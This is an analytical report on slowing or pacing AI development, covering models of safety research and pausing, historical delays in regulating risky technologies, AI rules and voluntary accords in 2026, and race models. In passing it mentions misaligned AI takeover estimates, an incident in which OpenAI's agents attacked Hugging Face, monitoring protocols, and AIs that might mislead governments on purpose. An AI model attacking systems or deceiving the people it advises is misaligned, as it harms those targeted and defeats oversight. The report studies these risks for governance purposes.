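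The 75 percent is an input to Gan's model, based on a judgment in a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also derived the assumed productivity of safety research from that group's judgment that strict regulation would cut the risk to about 40 percent. Other estimates are much lower. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5 to 10 percent. A lower starting risk would reduce the 8 percent. It would not change the 57 and 69 percent limits, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion.

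The monthly ceiling also limits total risk less than it appears to. A company that stayed exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Gan's plan has a much lower chance only because its risk stays far below the ceiling most of the time.

### Slowing down without learning

Gan also considers the case where safety research achieves nothing. In that case, a rule that cuts the share of computing power used for capability research, stretching development from 18 months to 30, *raises* the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that makes researchers use older models raises it by 16.8 points, because it slows development most near the end, when the models are most dangerous. As in the state-risk argument, the company spends longer at each dangerous level without any gain in safety.

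A one-year pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything during it. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company moves through the dangerous levels faster afterwards. But this result assumes that going twice as fast only doubles the yearly transition hazard. If it more than doubles the hazard, the pause could raise the risk.

A company can also learn more without slowing down. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers shifting computing power from serving customers to safety research while capability research continues at its usual pace. In the main example, this reduces the risk from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent for someone who starts with the lower estimate. Some of the safety that people hope to gain by slowing AI down could therefore come from devoting more computing power to safety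 at the same speed.

### When to stop waiting

A month's pause is worthwhile if the safety knowledge gained removes more future danger than the month adds. In Gan's main example, a month's pause at the start lowers the total hazard from 1.39 to about 1.27. After about the sixteenth month, a pause raises the total hazard, because the current model is already very dangerous and little development remains for new safety knowledge to make safer. If stronger models made safety research much more productive and older knowledge became less useful over time, the best time for a year-long pause would move from the start to about the ninth month.

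Gan traces this comparison to Bostrom and to a 2021 model by Damon Binder. Binder's rule applies to any technology that is dangerous to launch but would protect people from other dangers afterwards. Let p be the chance that launching it causes an existential catastrophe, and let b be the yearly chance of one from everything else. Humanity comes through safely if it survives until the launch and then survives the launch itself. It should keep waiting as long as another year would raise its chance of surviving the launch by a larger proportion than b. If safety work reduces the launch risk at a constant rate r, the time to launch is when

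p = b / (b + r)

Suppose launching today carries a 20 percent risk, safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and other dangers add 0.1 percent a year. Humanity should then wait about 29 years, until the launch risk is just under 1 percent. The total risk, including the danger during the wait, is less than 4 percent.

If the other dangers never fall below some fixed level, society should eventually launch, however risky the launch is, because those dangers will otherwise certainly destroy it. Bostrom's timing formula for existing people has almost the same form, but uses the ordinary death rate in place of b. It gives much shorter waits, because people die of old age far more often than civilisations end.

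A government may also use a higher b than humanity should, because it treats its own destruction as equal to humanity's. If it saw a 1 percent chance each year of losing a nuclear war, it would launch the technology after about eight years, at a risk of 9 percent. Sharing a new safety technique could backfire by making the technology safe enough for such a government to launch but still too dangerous for everyone else.

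### What people would need to measure

All these models depend on today's hazard rate, which no one can measure directly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner took their 0.1 percent a year from an often-cited figure in Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. Survival so far is weak evidence about the rate, as it would be for existential security. Surviving the 81 years since the first nuclear weapons is only about twice as likely at 0.1 percent a year as at 1 percent.

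Researchers could learn more about whether rushing is disproportionately dangerous by, for example, comparing accidents per thousand experiments in laboratories working at different speeds. They would learn how haste affects ordinary accidents, but they might not learn much about the rare ones that could end civilisation.

Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe either. Researchers can at least test whether a safety method developed for one AI model still works on the next, stronger one. The answer matters a lot in Gan's model. If half of what researchers learn becomes useless by the end of the period, the plan to spend a year on safety first works only if research is more productive than the main example assumes.

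A regulator would need only good evidence that productivity is above the minimum, not an exact figure. But a test can measure only how often a model misbehaves under test conditions. To estimate the monthly chance of catastrophe from that, the regulator would also need to know how often such misbehaviour leads to disaster, and there are no past disasters to base this on.

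## Whether institutions catch up with technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for faster development assumes that policymakers respond sensibly to danger. Past technologies give some evidence of how quickly they respond. This table gives the dates of four technologies, the first clear warning about each, and the first response that made a large difference.

| Technology | Start | Clear warning | Effective response | Wait after warning | Harm in the meantime |
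|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory labour, Britain | 1771 | 1784 | 1833 | 49 years | Illness, injury and exhaustion among tens of thousands of children |
| Cars, United States | 1908 | 1924 | 1966 | 42 years | About 1.4 million deaths |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | About 1930 | 1974 | 1987 | 13 years | Ozone loss that will last into the 2060s |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1945 | 1968, in part | 23 years | At least four more nuclear states and several near misses |

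The dates involve some judgment. If Britain's first factory law, passed in 1802, counts as an effective response, the first wait falls from 49 years to 18.

That law achieved little, however. It came 31 years after Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill in 1771, and 18 years after local doctors recommended shorter hours for children following a 1784 outbreak of fever at a mill near Manchester. The 1802 law mainly protected pauper apprentices, just as mill owners were turning to steam power and hiring children who lived with their parents. It also relied on unpaid local visitors to enforce it. In 1833 Parliament created paid inspectors, four of them for about 3,000 textile mills. They struggled to check children's ages because England had no civil register of births until 1837. Surgeons judged age by appearance, and one dentist proposed estimating it from the number of teeth.

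American road safety improved long before the federal government took charge of it. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called a national conference on the subject in 1924, when about 18,000 Americans died in car crashes. States and cities introduced traffic lights, driving licences and better roads, and by 1966 the death rate per mile had fallen by about two thirds. But people drove so much more that yearly deaths rose to about 51,000. Safety campaigns focused mostly on how people drove, while manufacturers designed cars much as they liked. Congress gave the government power to regulate car design in 1966, a year after the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*. By 2019 the death rate per mile was four fifths lower than in 1966.

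Governments acted much faster on chlorofluorocarbons. The United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978, four years after Molina and Rowland's warning. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the century. They signed before scientists had confirmed that the chemicals caused the hole. Later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out.

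### Nuclear weapons after 1945

The danger of nuclear weapons was clear as soon as they were used. In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for controlling them to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the uranium mines, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and insisted on keeping its veto, so each side was asking the other to take the first risk. By the end of the year the Baruch Plan had effectively failed, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

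Governments later settled for a more limited agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the existing nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. In 1963, John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The treaty is probably part of the reason, but many countries also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them or found the bomb too expensive.

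The treaty did much less about the weapons that already existed. In *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), Patricia Lewis and colleagues examined 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which someone came close to using nuclear weapons. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet satellite system showed five American missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. His superiors might have caught the error anyway, but they would have had only minutes to do so. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

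### Why some responses came sooner

The governments that limited chlorofluorocarbons had several advantages. One company, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply, and it expected to sell the substitutes. Scientists could measure the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so refusing to join was expensive. By contrast, mill children had almost nobody to speak for them in politics, and Manchester had no member of Parliament of its own until 1832. With nuclear weapons, each government thought that it might lose the next war if it gave up the technology.

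*Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a more general pattern in which regulation lags behind a new technology and then catches up. It lags because the benefits tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while the harms are delayed and spread widely, so those who want controls usually fail in their first attempt or two. As the technology spreads, they find it easier to show that the harm is large and that firms can afford to reduce it. By the article's standard, this is a success only if nature is "sufficiently forgiving", meaning that the damage does not become irreversible before regulation catches up.

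The article also counts civilian nuclear power as a success, even though governments have controlled nuclear weapons badly. It puts the death toll from Chernobyl, the worst accident, at about 35 people soon afterwards and a projected 4,000 from later cancers. American coal power killed an estimated 13,200 people through respiratory illness in 2010 alone. These figures leave out the evacuation of whole towns, but the difference is still large. A few hundred power stations are easier to supervise than millions of cars. Hardly anyone who runs a reactor wants it to fail, whereas governments that build nuclear weapons want to be able to use them.

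Advanced AI shares features with both the cases where institutions caught up and the cases where they didn't. Only a few companies can build the most capable models, which makes inspection easier, as with ozone-depleting chemicals. But rival states see AI as a source of military power, and nobody has a safer substitute to sell or an instrument that measures the danger.

### Failures that leave no historians

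These cases all come from a civilisation that survived. Suppose a thousand planets each built nuclear weapons, and after eighty years a third had destroyed themselves. Historians on the surviving planets would find no such war in their records, whether a third of the planets had failed or only one. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analyse this kind of bias in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), mostly for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. If they are right, humanity's survival since 1945 is even weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

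The bias hides only the worst outcomes, though. A nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity would have left many people to record it, so the absence of such a war is some evidence of restraint, or at least of eighty years of luck. Near misses are also informative because people survive to record them.

Luck also mattered with the ozone layer. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine does. He thought that if manufacturers had developed bromine compounds instead of chlorine compounds, a catastrophic ozone hole would have covered the whole world in the 1970s, probably before scientists knew enough to identify the cause.

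The choice of cases can also make institutions look better, because well-known responses are the easiest to assign dates to. Thomas Midgley, who helped develop chlorofluorocarbons, had earlier developed leaded petrol. Doctors publicly warned about leaded petrol in 1925, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped 96 years later, in 2021.

### AI in 2026: rules in force

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complained that Congress can take several years to act, in which time AI could go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses. Policymakers were becoming more willing to act, but he feared that their early measures were "at least a year out of step" with the technology. He wanted binding tests for the most capable models, like those aircraft must pass.

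Amodei also attributes some of the delay to uncertainty. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have missed the important ones. Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. Amodei says a fixed list of requirements could easily lead a company to devote 95 percent of its compliance effort to things that turn out to matter very little. The 1802 factory law had much the same problem because it focused on apprentices.

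Governments have not been especially slow to respond to AI by historical standards, but the difficulty is how far AI advanced in the time they took. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement in May 2023 that AI posed a risk of extinction. If that counts as the clear warning, the European Union had binding powers over the most advanced models a little over three years later, compared with 13 years for the Montreal Protocol.

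In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, twelve days before the EU's AI Office could begin enforcing its rules on such models. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that Europe had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

Since 2 August the AI Office has been able to demand documents, access models to evaluate them, and order companies to reduce risks. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Companies with the most advanced models must address dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

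These are substantial powers, but the unit that evaluates the models had only 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a think tank, for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. Britain's four factory inspectors had far more sites to cover, but they could see whether a machine had a guard on it, and a model's safeguards are harder to inspect.

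The EU has postponed other rules, including those for uses of AI it classes as high-risk, such as scoring exams or sorting job applications. These rules have moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the law demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only gave the EU more time. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 national governments had told the Commission who their contact point for enforcement would be, seven months after the deadline for doing so.

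The EU moved faster against a narrow and obvious harm. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over sexually explicit images that its AI tool, Grok, had manipulated. A ban on AI systems that make such images without consent took effect on 2 December. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists eight other prohibitions, on practices such as social scoring, as effective since February 2025.

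### AI in 2026: promises

The US federal government relies mainly on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of protection. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee everything.

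The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, while Amodei called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

Anthropic has gone further by starting to work with embedded evaluators, as Amodei reported in November. These evaluators can notice problems that a company would leave out of a report to an auditor. But no law requires Anthropic to continue or other companies to do the same.

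Congress was still some way from passing binding rules on AI in September. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The states have so far done more than Congress. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require companies to be more open about safety.

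Governments can also use legal doctrines that long predate computers. In November California sued OpenAI over the July incident, arguing that the company's practices were a "public nuisance". The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The state also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. If courts accept that argument, voluntary promises could become partly enforceable, though companies might respond by promising less.

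### Whether AI could make institutions more capable

AI might also help institutions keep up. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could soon compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. At that pace, even a response as quick as the Montreal Protocol, which took 13 years, would arrive after 130 years' worth of change. They think society could leave some of the resulting problems until more capable AI can advise on them. Other problems would arise before then or would have to be settled early, for example if a small group were about to seize power. They therefore want governments to have useful AI tools for reasoning and decision-making as soon as possible.

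Such tools could improve all three parts of the capacity to manage. Better forecasts would improve foresight. AI could strengthen control by helping a small regulator read thousands of pages of company documents, or by searching for treaty terms that both sides would accept. It might also inspect a rival's laboratory and report only whether it had found a violation. This would reduce the fear of spying that has obstructed arms control since the Baruch Plan, but both governments would have to trust the inspector's software. AI might improve judgment by finding arguments people had overlooked and inconsistencies in their moral views.

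Researchers have tested some of these uses. *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, describes a system that takes each person's written opinion on a political question and drafts statements for the whole group. It predicts how each member would rank the statements, then revises the winner after members criticise it. In experiments in Britain, participants preferred the system's statements to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The results are encouraging, but the mediators weren't professionals, and the groups had much less at stake than two governments negotiating over weapons.

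Forecasting offers the clearest evidence of rapid improvement. According to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), AI systems took the top two places in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares a team of ten professional forecasters with one of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year earlier it was 20 points. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, a 20-point lead is roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome a 61 percent chance and giving it 50 percent.

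Better forecasts would not have solved most of the problem in the four historical cases, because most of the delay came after the warning. The gaps between technology and warning total 73 years, 44 of them for chlorofluorocarbons, while the gaps between warning and response total 127 years. In 1924, for example, American officials could already tell that people would go on dying on the roads. Tools for negotiation and oversight might therefore help more than tools for prediction, though there is less evidence that they work.

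### Help that arrives late or misleads

AI may also become dangerous before it becomes useful to governments. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, whereas a ministry may need years to buy it, check it and train staff to use it. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that people can develop useful applications sooner by collecting the right data, building products around existing models and paying for early use. This kind of differential technological development may well work for tools that need little more than money and data, but it won't speed up legislation.

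Governments may also have to trust advice before they can check it. Metaculus can score a forecaster on hundreds of questions that resolve within months, but nobody can build a similar record on whether a new technology will end civilisation. An AI that is excellent at short-term questions might be wrong about that one. It might also mislead people on purpose, or because its developer trained it to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

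This is less of a problem where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. If an AI finds a loophole in a draft treaty, a lawyer can check whether it is there by reading the clause. Governments could start with tasks like these and rely on advice they cannot verify much later, if at all. But they might be tempted to stop at the easy tasks. Liu, Lauta and Maas warn in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2024) that when a simple technical fix is available, politicians may adopt it for show and neglect more difficult reforms.

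Even perfectly reliable forecasts would not determine which goals to pursue. If Truman had known in 1945 exactly how many people each option would kill, he would still have had to decide whether anything could justify killing a city's civilians to end a war. Helping people agree doesn't settle such questions either, because the agreement they reach depends on who takes part. A system that found common ground among British voters in 1784 would have left out the mill children and nearly everyone in Manchester.

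## Whether a society can hold back a technology that others want

If all of humanity decided not to build a technology, nobody would have it. A single country or company can't ensure that, because others may build the technology even if it holds back. Its leaders can therefore believe that the world should wait and still conclude that they should go ahead.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complains that people who ask what "we" should do often mean their own country without noticing. She points out that if the United States would slow down were it not for China, then China is in a great position to reduce the danger, because it could propose that both slow down and the United States would accept.

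### The argument that someone worse will build it

A country or company that goes ahead despite its doubts usually relies on an argument with four premises:

1. If we hold back, a rival will build the technology anyway, at about the same time.
2. It would do more harm in the rival's hands than in ours.
3. Our work will not make the rival start sooner, move faster or take less care.
4. Getting there first will let us prevent the harm that the rival would have done.

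Suppose the technology carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if we build it and 15 percent if the rival does. Leaving the benefits aside, building it is safer than holding back only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to build it when we don't. If competing with the rival makes us careless and raises our own risk to 15 percent, building it is no safer than holding back, even if the rival is certain to build it.

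All four premises seemed reasonable when the Manhattan Project began in 1942. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission, the German army had been studying its uses since 1939, and a bomb in Hitler's hands would have been disastrous. But the army had already concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. The Americans learned this in November 1944, when an intelligence mission read captured papers in Strasbourg. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the project only to deter Hitler, left Los Alamos at the end of that year, and was the only scientist to leave because there was no German bomb to deter.

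The others were still working at full speed after Germany surrendered. By then the target was Japan, which had no serious bomb project, and some officials hoped the weapon would also give them leverage over the Soviet Union. Events also counted against the third premise. Soviet spies passed on the American design, Stalin ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki.

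None of this makes the decision of 1942 a mistake, because nobody in Washington could have known how little the Germans would achieve. But the argument held for only about two years, and the American government did not reconsider the project when the German threat disappeared. Anyone who relies on the argument today should keep checking its premises. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the third premise for AI, arguing that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race and also gives up some safety for speed, so racing may not serve even that country's own interests.

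### Whether every technology gets built eventually

People often defend the first premise by saying that technology is inevitable. In a careful version of this idea, the *technological completion conjecture*, Nick Bostrom proposes that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter that shares its title with Sandbrink's paper, says more simply that if something is doable, somebody will eventually do it. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flying with an airscrew, and helicopters arrived a few centuries later. In 1991, engineers finished most of a calculating machine that Charles Babbage had designed in the nineteenth century.

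The conjecture is plausible, but it doesn't specify when a technology will be built. Babbage's machine, for example, was built so late that nobody needed it. Nobody can refute the conjecture by pointing to an unbuilt machine, since somebody might still build it in a thousand years. The argument that someone worse will build a technology holds only if a rival will build it soon, which the conjecture gives no reason to expect.

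Technologies can also go undeveloped for a long time even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. According to Grace, nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

Even if every technology arrives eventually, the order matters. Sandberg sees no strong reason why people had to invent vaccines after long sea voyages. Had vaccines come first, they would have spared the peoples of the Americas some terrible epidemics.

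### What people have left unbuilt

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected cases in which people delayed or abandoned a technology that looked valuable, and he describes some of them in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Countries started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. In England, inventors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

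These examples come from a much longer working list, in which Maas graded each candidate by his own judgment of how strong the restraint was and how well it carries over to advanced AI. Because he searched for cases of restraint, the list can't be used to estimate how often people resist a tempting technology. Many of the cases also involve cost, infighting or lack of interest. Maas concedes that motives are hard to untangle, but thinks the true number is probably higher than his survey suggests, because failed arms control is remembered better than weapons that were never built. Both points seem right, so the list refutes the claim that valuable technologies are always built, but doesn't show that restraint is likely in any given case.

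Grace, who has studied the same question at the research group AI Impacts, has a list that is more about safety and ethics. It includes geoengineering, human cloning and a ban on American trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s while the disease killed 500,000 people a year. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* is stricter and counts only cases where concern about ethics or distant people overcame a strong incentive. By October 2023 the group had investigated only three cases. It estimated that countries that refused nuclear power gave up between $1 billion and $10 billion a year, and that not running Covid-19 vaccine trials that deliberately infected volunteers lost at least $1 trillion and 100,000 lives. Societies can clearly hold back technologies in this way, but doing so can be a terrible mistake.

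Sandberg also looks at failures. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely to please dairy farmers, and the American government tried in the 1990s to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad. He warns that two often-cited successes, the Chinese bans on sea trade and the Ottoman ban on printing, are historically doubtful. None of the bans he studied was completely effective, but he thinks bans can work when the technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority makes the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved.

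### Three cases from biology

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of work with recombinant DNA, meaning DNA joined from different sources. One was giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other was inserting DNA from animal viruses.

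About 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, the following February and replaced the pause with rules. Low-risk experiments could go ahead in ordinary laboratories. Riskier ones needed sealed rooms, or bacteria too weak to survive outside, and a few stayed off limits. The National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976, then relaxed them as the feared harms did not appear. By 1978 scientists had used the technique to make human insulin.

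No open laboratory is known to have broken the pause. But the Soviet Union, which sent scientists to Asilomar, was setting up a secret weapons programme at about the same time. Its researchers later engineered antibiotic-resistant bacteria, work that Berg's letter had asked everyone to postpone.

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to try this in a pregnancy until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had edited twin girls as embryos to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. Clinics could already prevent a father from passing on the virus, so the girls had little to gain. The public learned of the experiment only after the twins' birth. A third edited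 child was born later, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

The prohibition remained in place after him. In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited such pregnancies, a few with exceptions, and that no country explicitly allowed them. In July 2026 Toby Ord cited genetic enhancement as something people have learned to do but mostly don't want to. That may be changing. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, raised about $30 million to study whether doctors could edit embryos safely.

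Restraint came much earlier with mirror life. Proteins and DNA can have left- or right-handed forms, like gloves, and every known organism uses the same ones. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems might largely fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not control it either. It could then infect people, animals and plants almost unopposed. They thought nobody could make one for at least a decade, and asked scientists not to try and funders not to support the work. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

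Researchers met in Paris and Manchester the next year to discuss where to set limits on the research. The hard case is a mirror ribosome, the machinery that would build mirror proteins. It could help make drugs that the body breaks down slowly, but it would also remove a large obstacle to making a living mirror cell.

| | Recombinant DNA | Heritable genome editing | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
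| Expected gain | Large, and clear within a few years | Small so far, perhaps large later | Small, since useful mirror molecules don't need a living cell |
| Capable actors | Probably dozens of laboratories, mostly on public grants | Many laboratories and fertility clinics | None yet |
| Visibility | High in universities, none in secret programmes | Low until a birth | Fairly high while it takes a large effort |
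| Durability | Seven months, then rules | One known breach, then stronger enforcement | Untested |

The pause in which scientists gave up the most was also the shortest, and it ended with the work being allowed. The longer-lasting restraints concern things that few people badly want. Sandberg likewise says that bans on human cloning have held because demand is so low. These cases offer only modest encouragement to anyone who hopes to hold back AI, which promises more money and power than all three put together. CNAS (2022), an American defence think tank, cites research by Sean Watts finding that states have historically resisted limits on weapons that promise dominance.

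### When it pays to race

Grace uses a simple game to show that a dangerous technology need not lead to a race. Two players each decide whether to build it. Building costs 1 unit. A player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units, provided that both survive. If anyone builds, there is a chance *p* that everything is destroyed, which costs each player 10. The expected results for one player are:

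| | The other builds | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −1 − 10*p* | 9 − 20*p* |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

If *p* is below 45 percent, each player does better by building, whatever the other does. Both therefore build and end up worse off than if neither had, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If *p* is above 90 percent, neither should build even if the other does. Between those values, each player does best by copying the other, so two players who trust each other can safely hold back.

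Grace says she made up the payoffs, and different payoffs would change the thresholds. In practice, each player's choice depends on the risk it believes in. Two governments that both think the danger is 10 percent will race, and evidence that convinced them both it was 60 percent would make an agreement possible even if nothing else changed. If only one of them were convinced, the other would still build.

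### Why racers cut safety

Racers may also choose how careful to be. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and picks a safety level between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Teams also differ in *enmity*, how much they mind a rival winning, which ranges from 0 (they don't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's safe victory is as bad for them as a disaster).

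If every team knows every team's skill, the leader will choose

safety = lead in skill / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. With any more safety than that, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. Suppose the lead is 0.2. At full enmity the leader picks a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent. If it falls to 0.2, the leader can afford to be completely safe.

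Adding teams raises the risk of disaster because the top two are then likely to be closer in skill. If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is total, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Information also raises the risk, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When two such teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent, because a team that can't tell whether it is behind has less reason to gamble.

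*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms with limited resources. A firm that puts more into speed is more likely to come first but has less left for safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts the whole industry towards speed and raises the chance that the winning system is disastrous. Below a critical market size, a firm can expect to gain from achieving artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks), but above that size firms keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if it succeeds.

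This follows from the first premise of the "someone worse" argument, though it sounds irrational. A firm that drops out still suffers the catastrophe if a rival causes one, and it loses its chance at the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar zone, called the "suicide region", and suggests well-designed legal liability as a way to escape it.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public competitor can sometimes help. More resources for every firm always bring the technology sooner, but they raise the risk on one side of the critical size and lower it on the other. A government that limited computing power without knowing which side it was on could therefore increase the risk. Mergers would also concentrate power in fewer companies, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is a danger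 in itself.

In these models the racers can't watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms change speed at any moment while safety research advances in the background. Firms that are level with each other may both pause if their technology is only a little ahead of what is safe. If it is far ahead, they both race, because a pause would have to last a long time before safety research caught up. This complicates the advice to pause late, since competitors may find an early pause easier to keep, even though researchers may learn more from a late one.

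According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews work on this kind of race, hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Knowing a rival's position is dangerous if a team can only try to overtake, but useful if the team can offer to slow down and check that the rival does the same.

### When one mistaken actor is enough

A society can fail to hold back a technology even if nobody wants to win a race. Suppose several well-meaning laboratories can each release a technology that would cause a net harm of 1 unit. Each laboratory estimates the effect independently, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Any one laboratory has a 16 percent chance of wrongly concluding that release would do good. The chance that at least one releases the technology is 58 percent with five laboratories and 97 percent with twenty.

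Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. They propose that each actor consider the others' judgment before acting alone. If the five laboratories agreed to release the technology only when at least three of them favoured it, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to about 3 percent. The rule depends on every laboratory following it, and it does not stop one that wants to cause harm.

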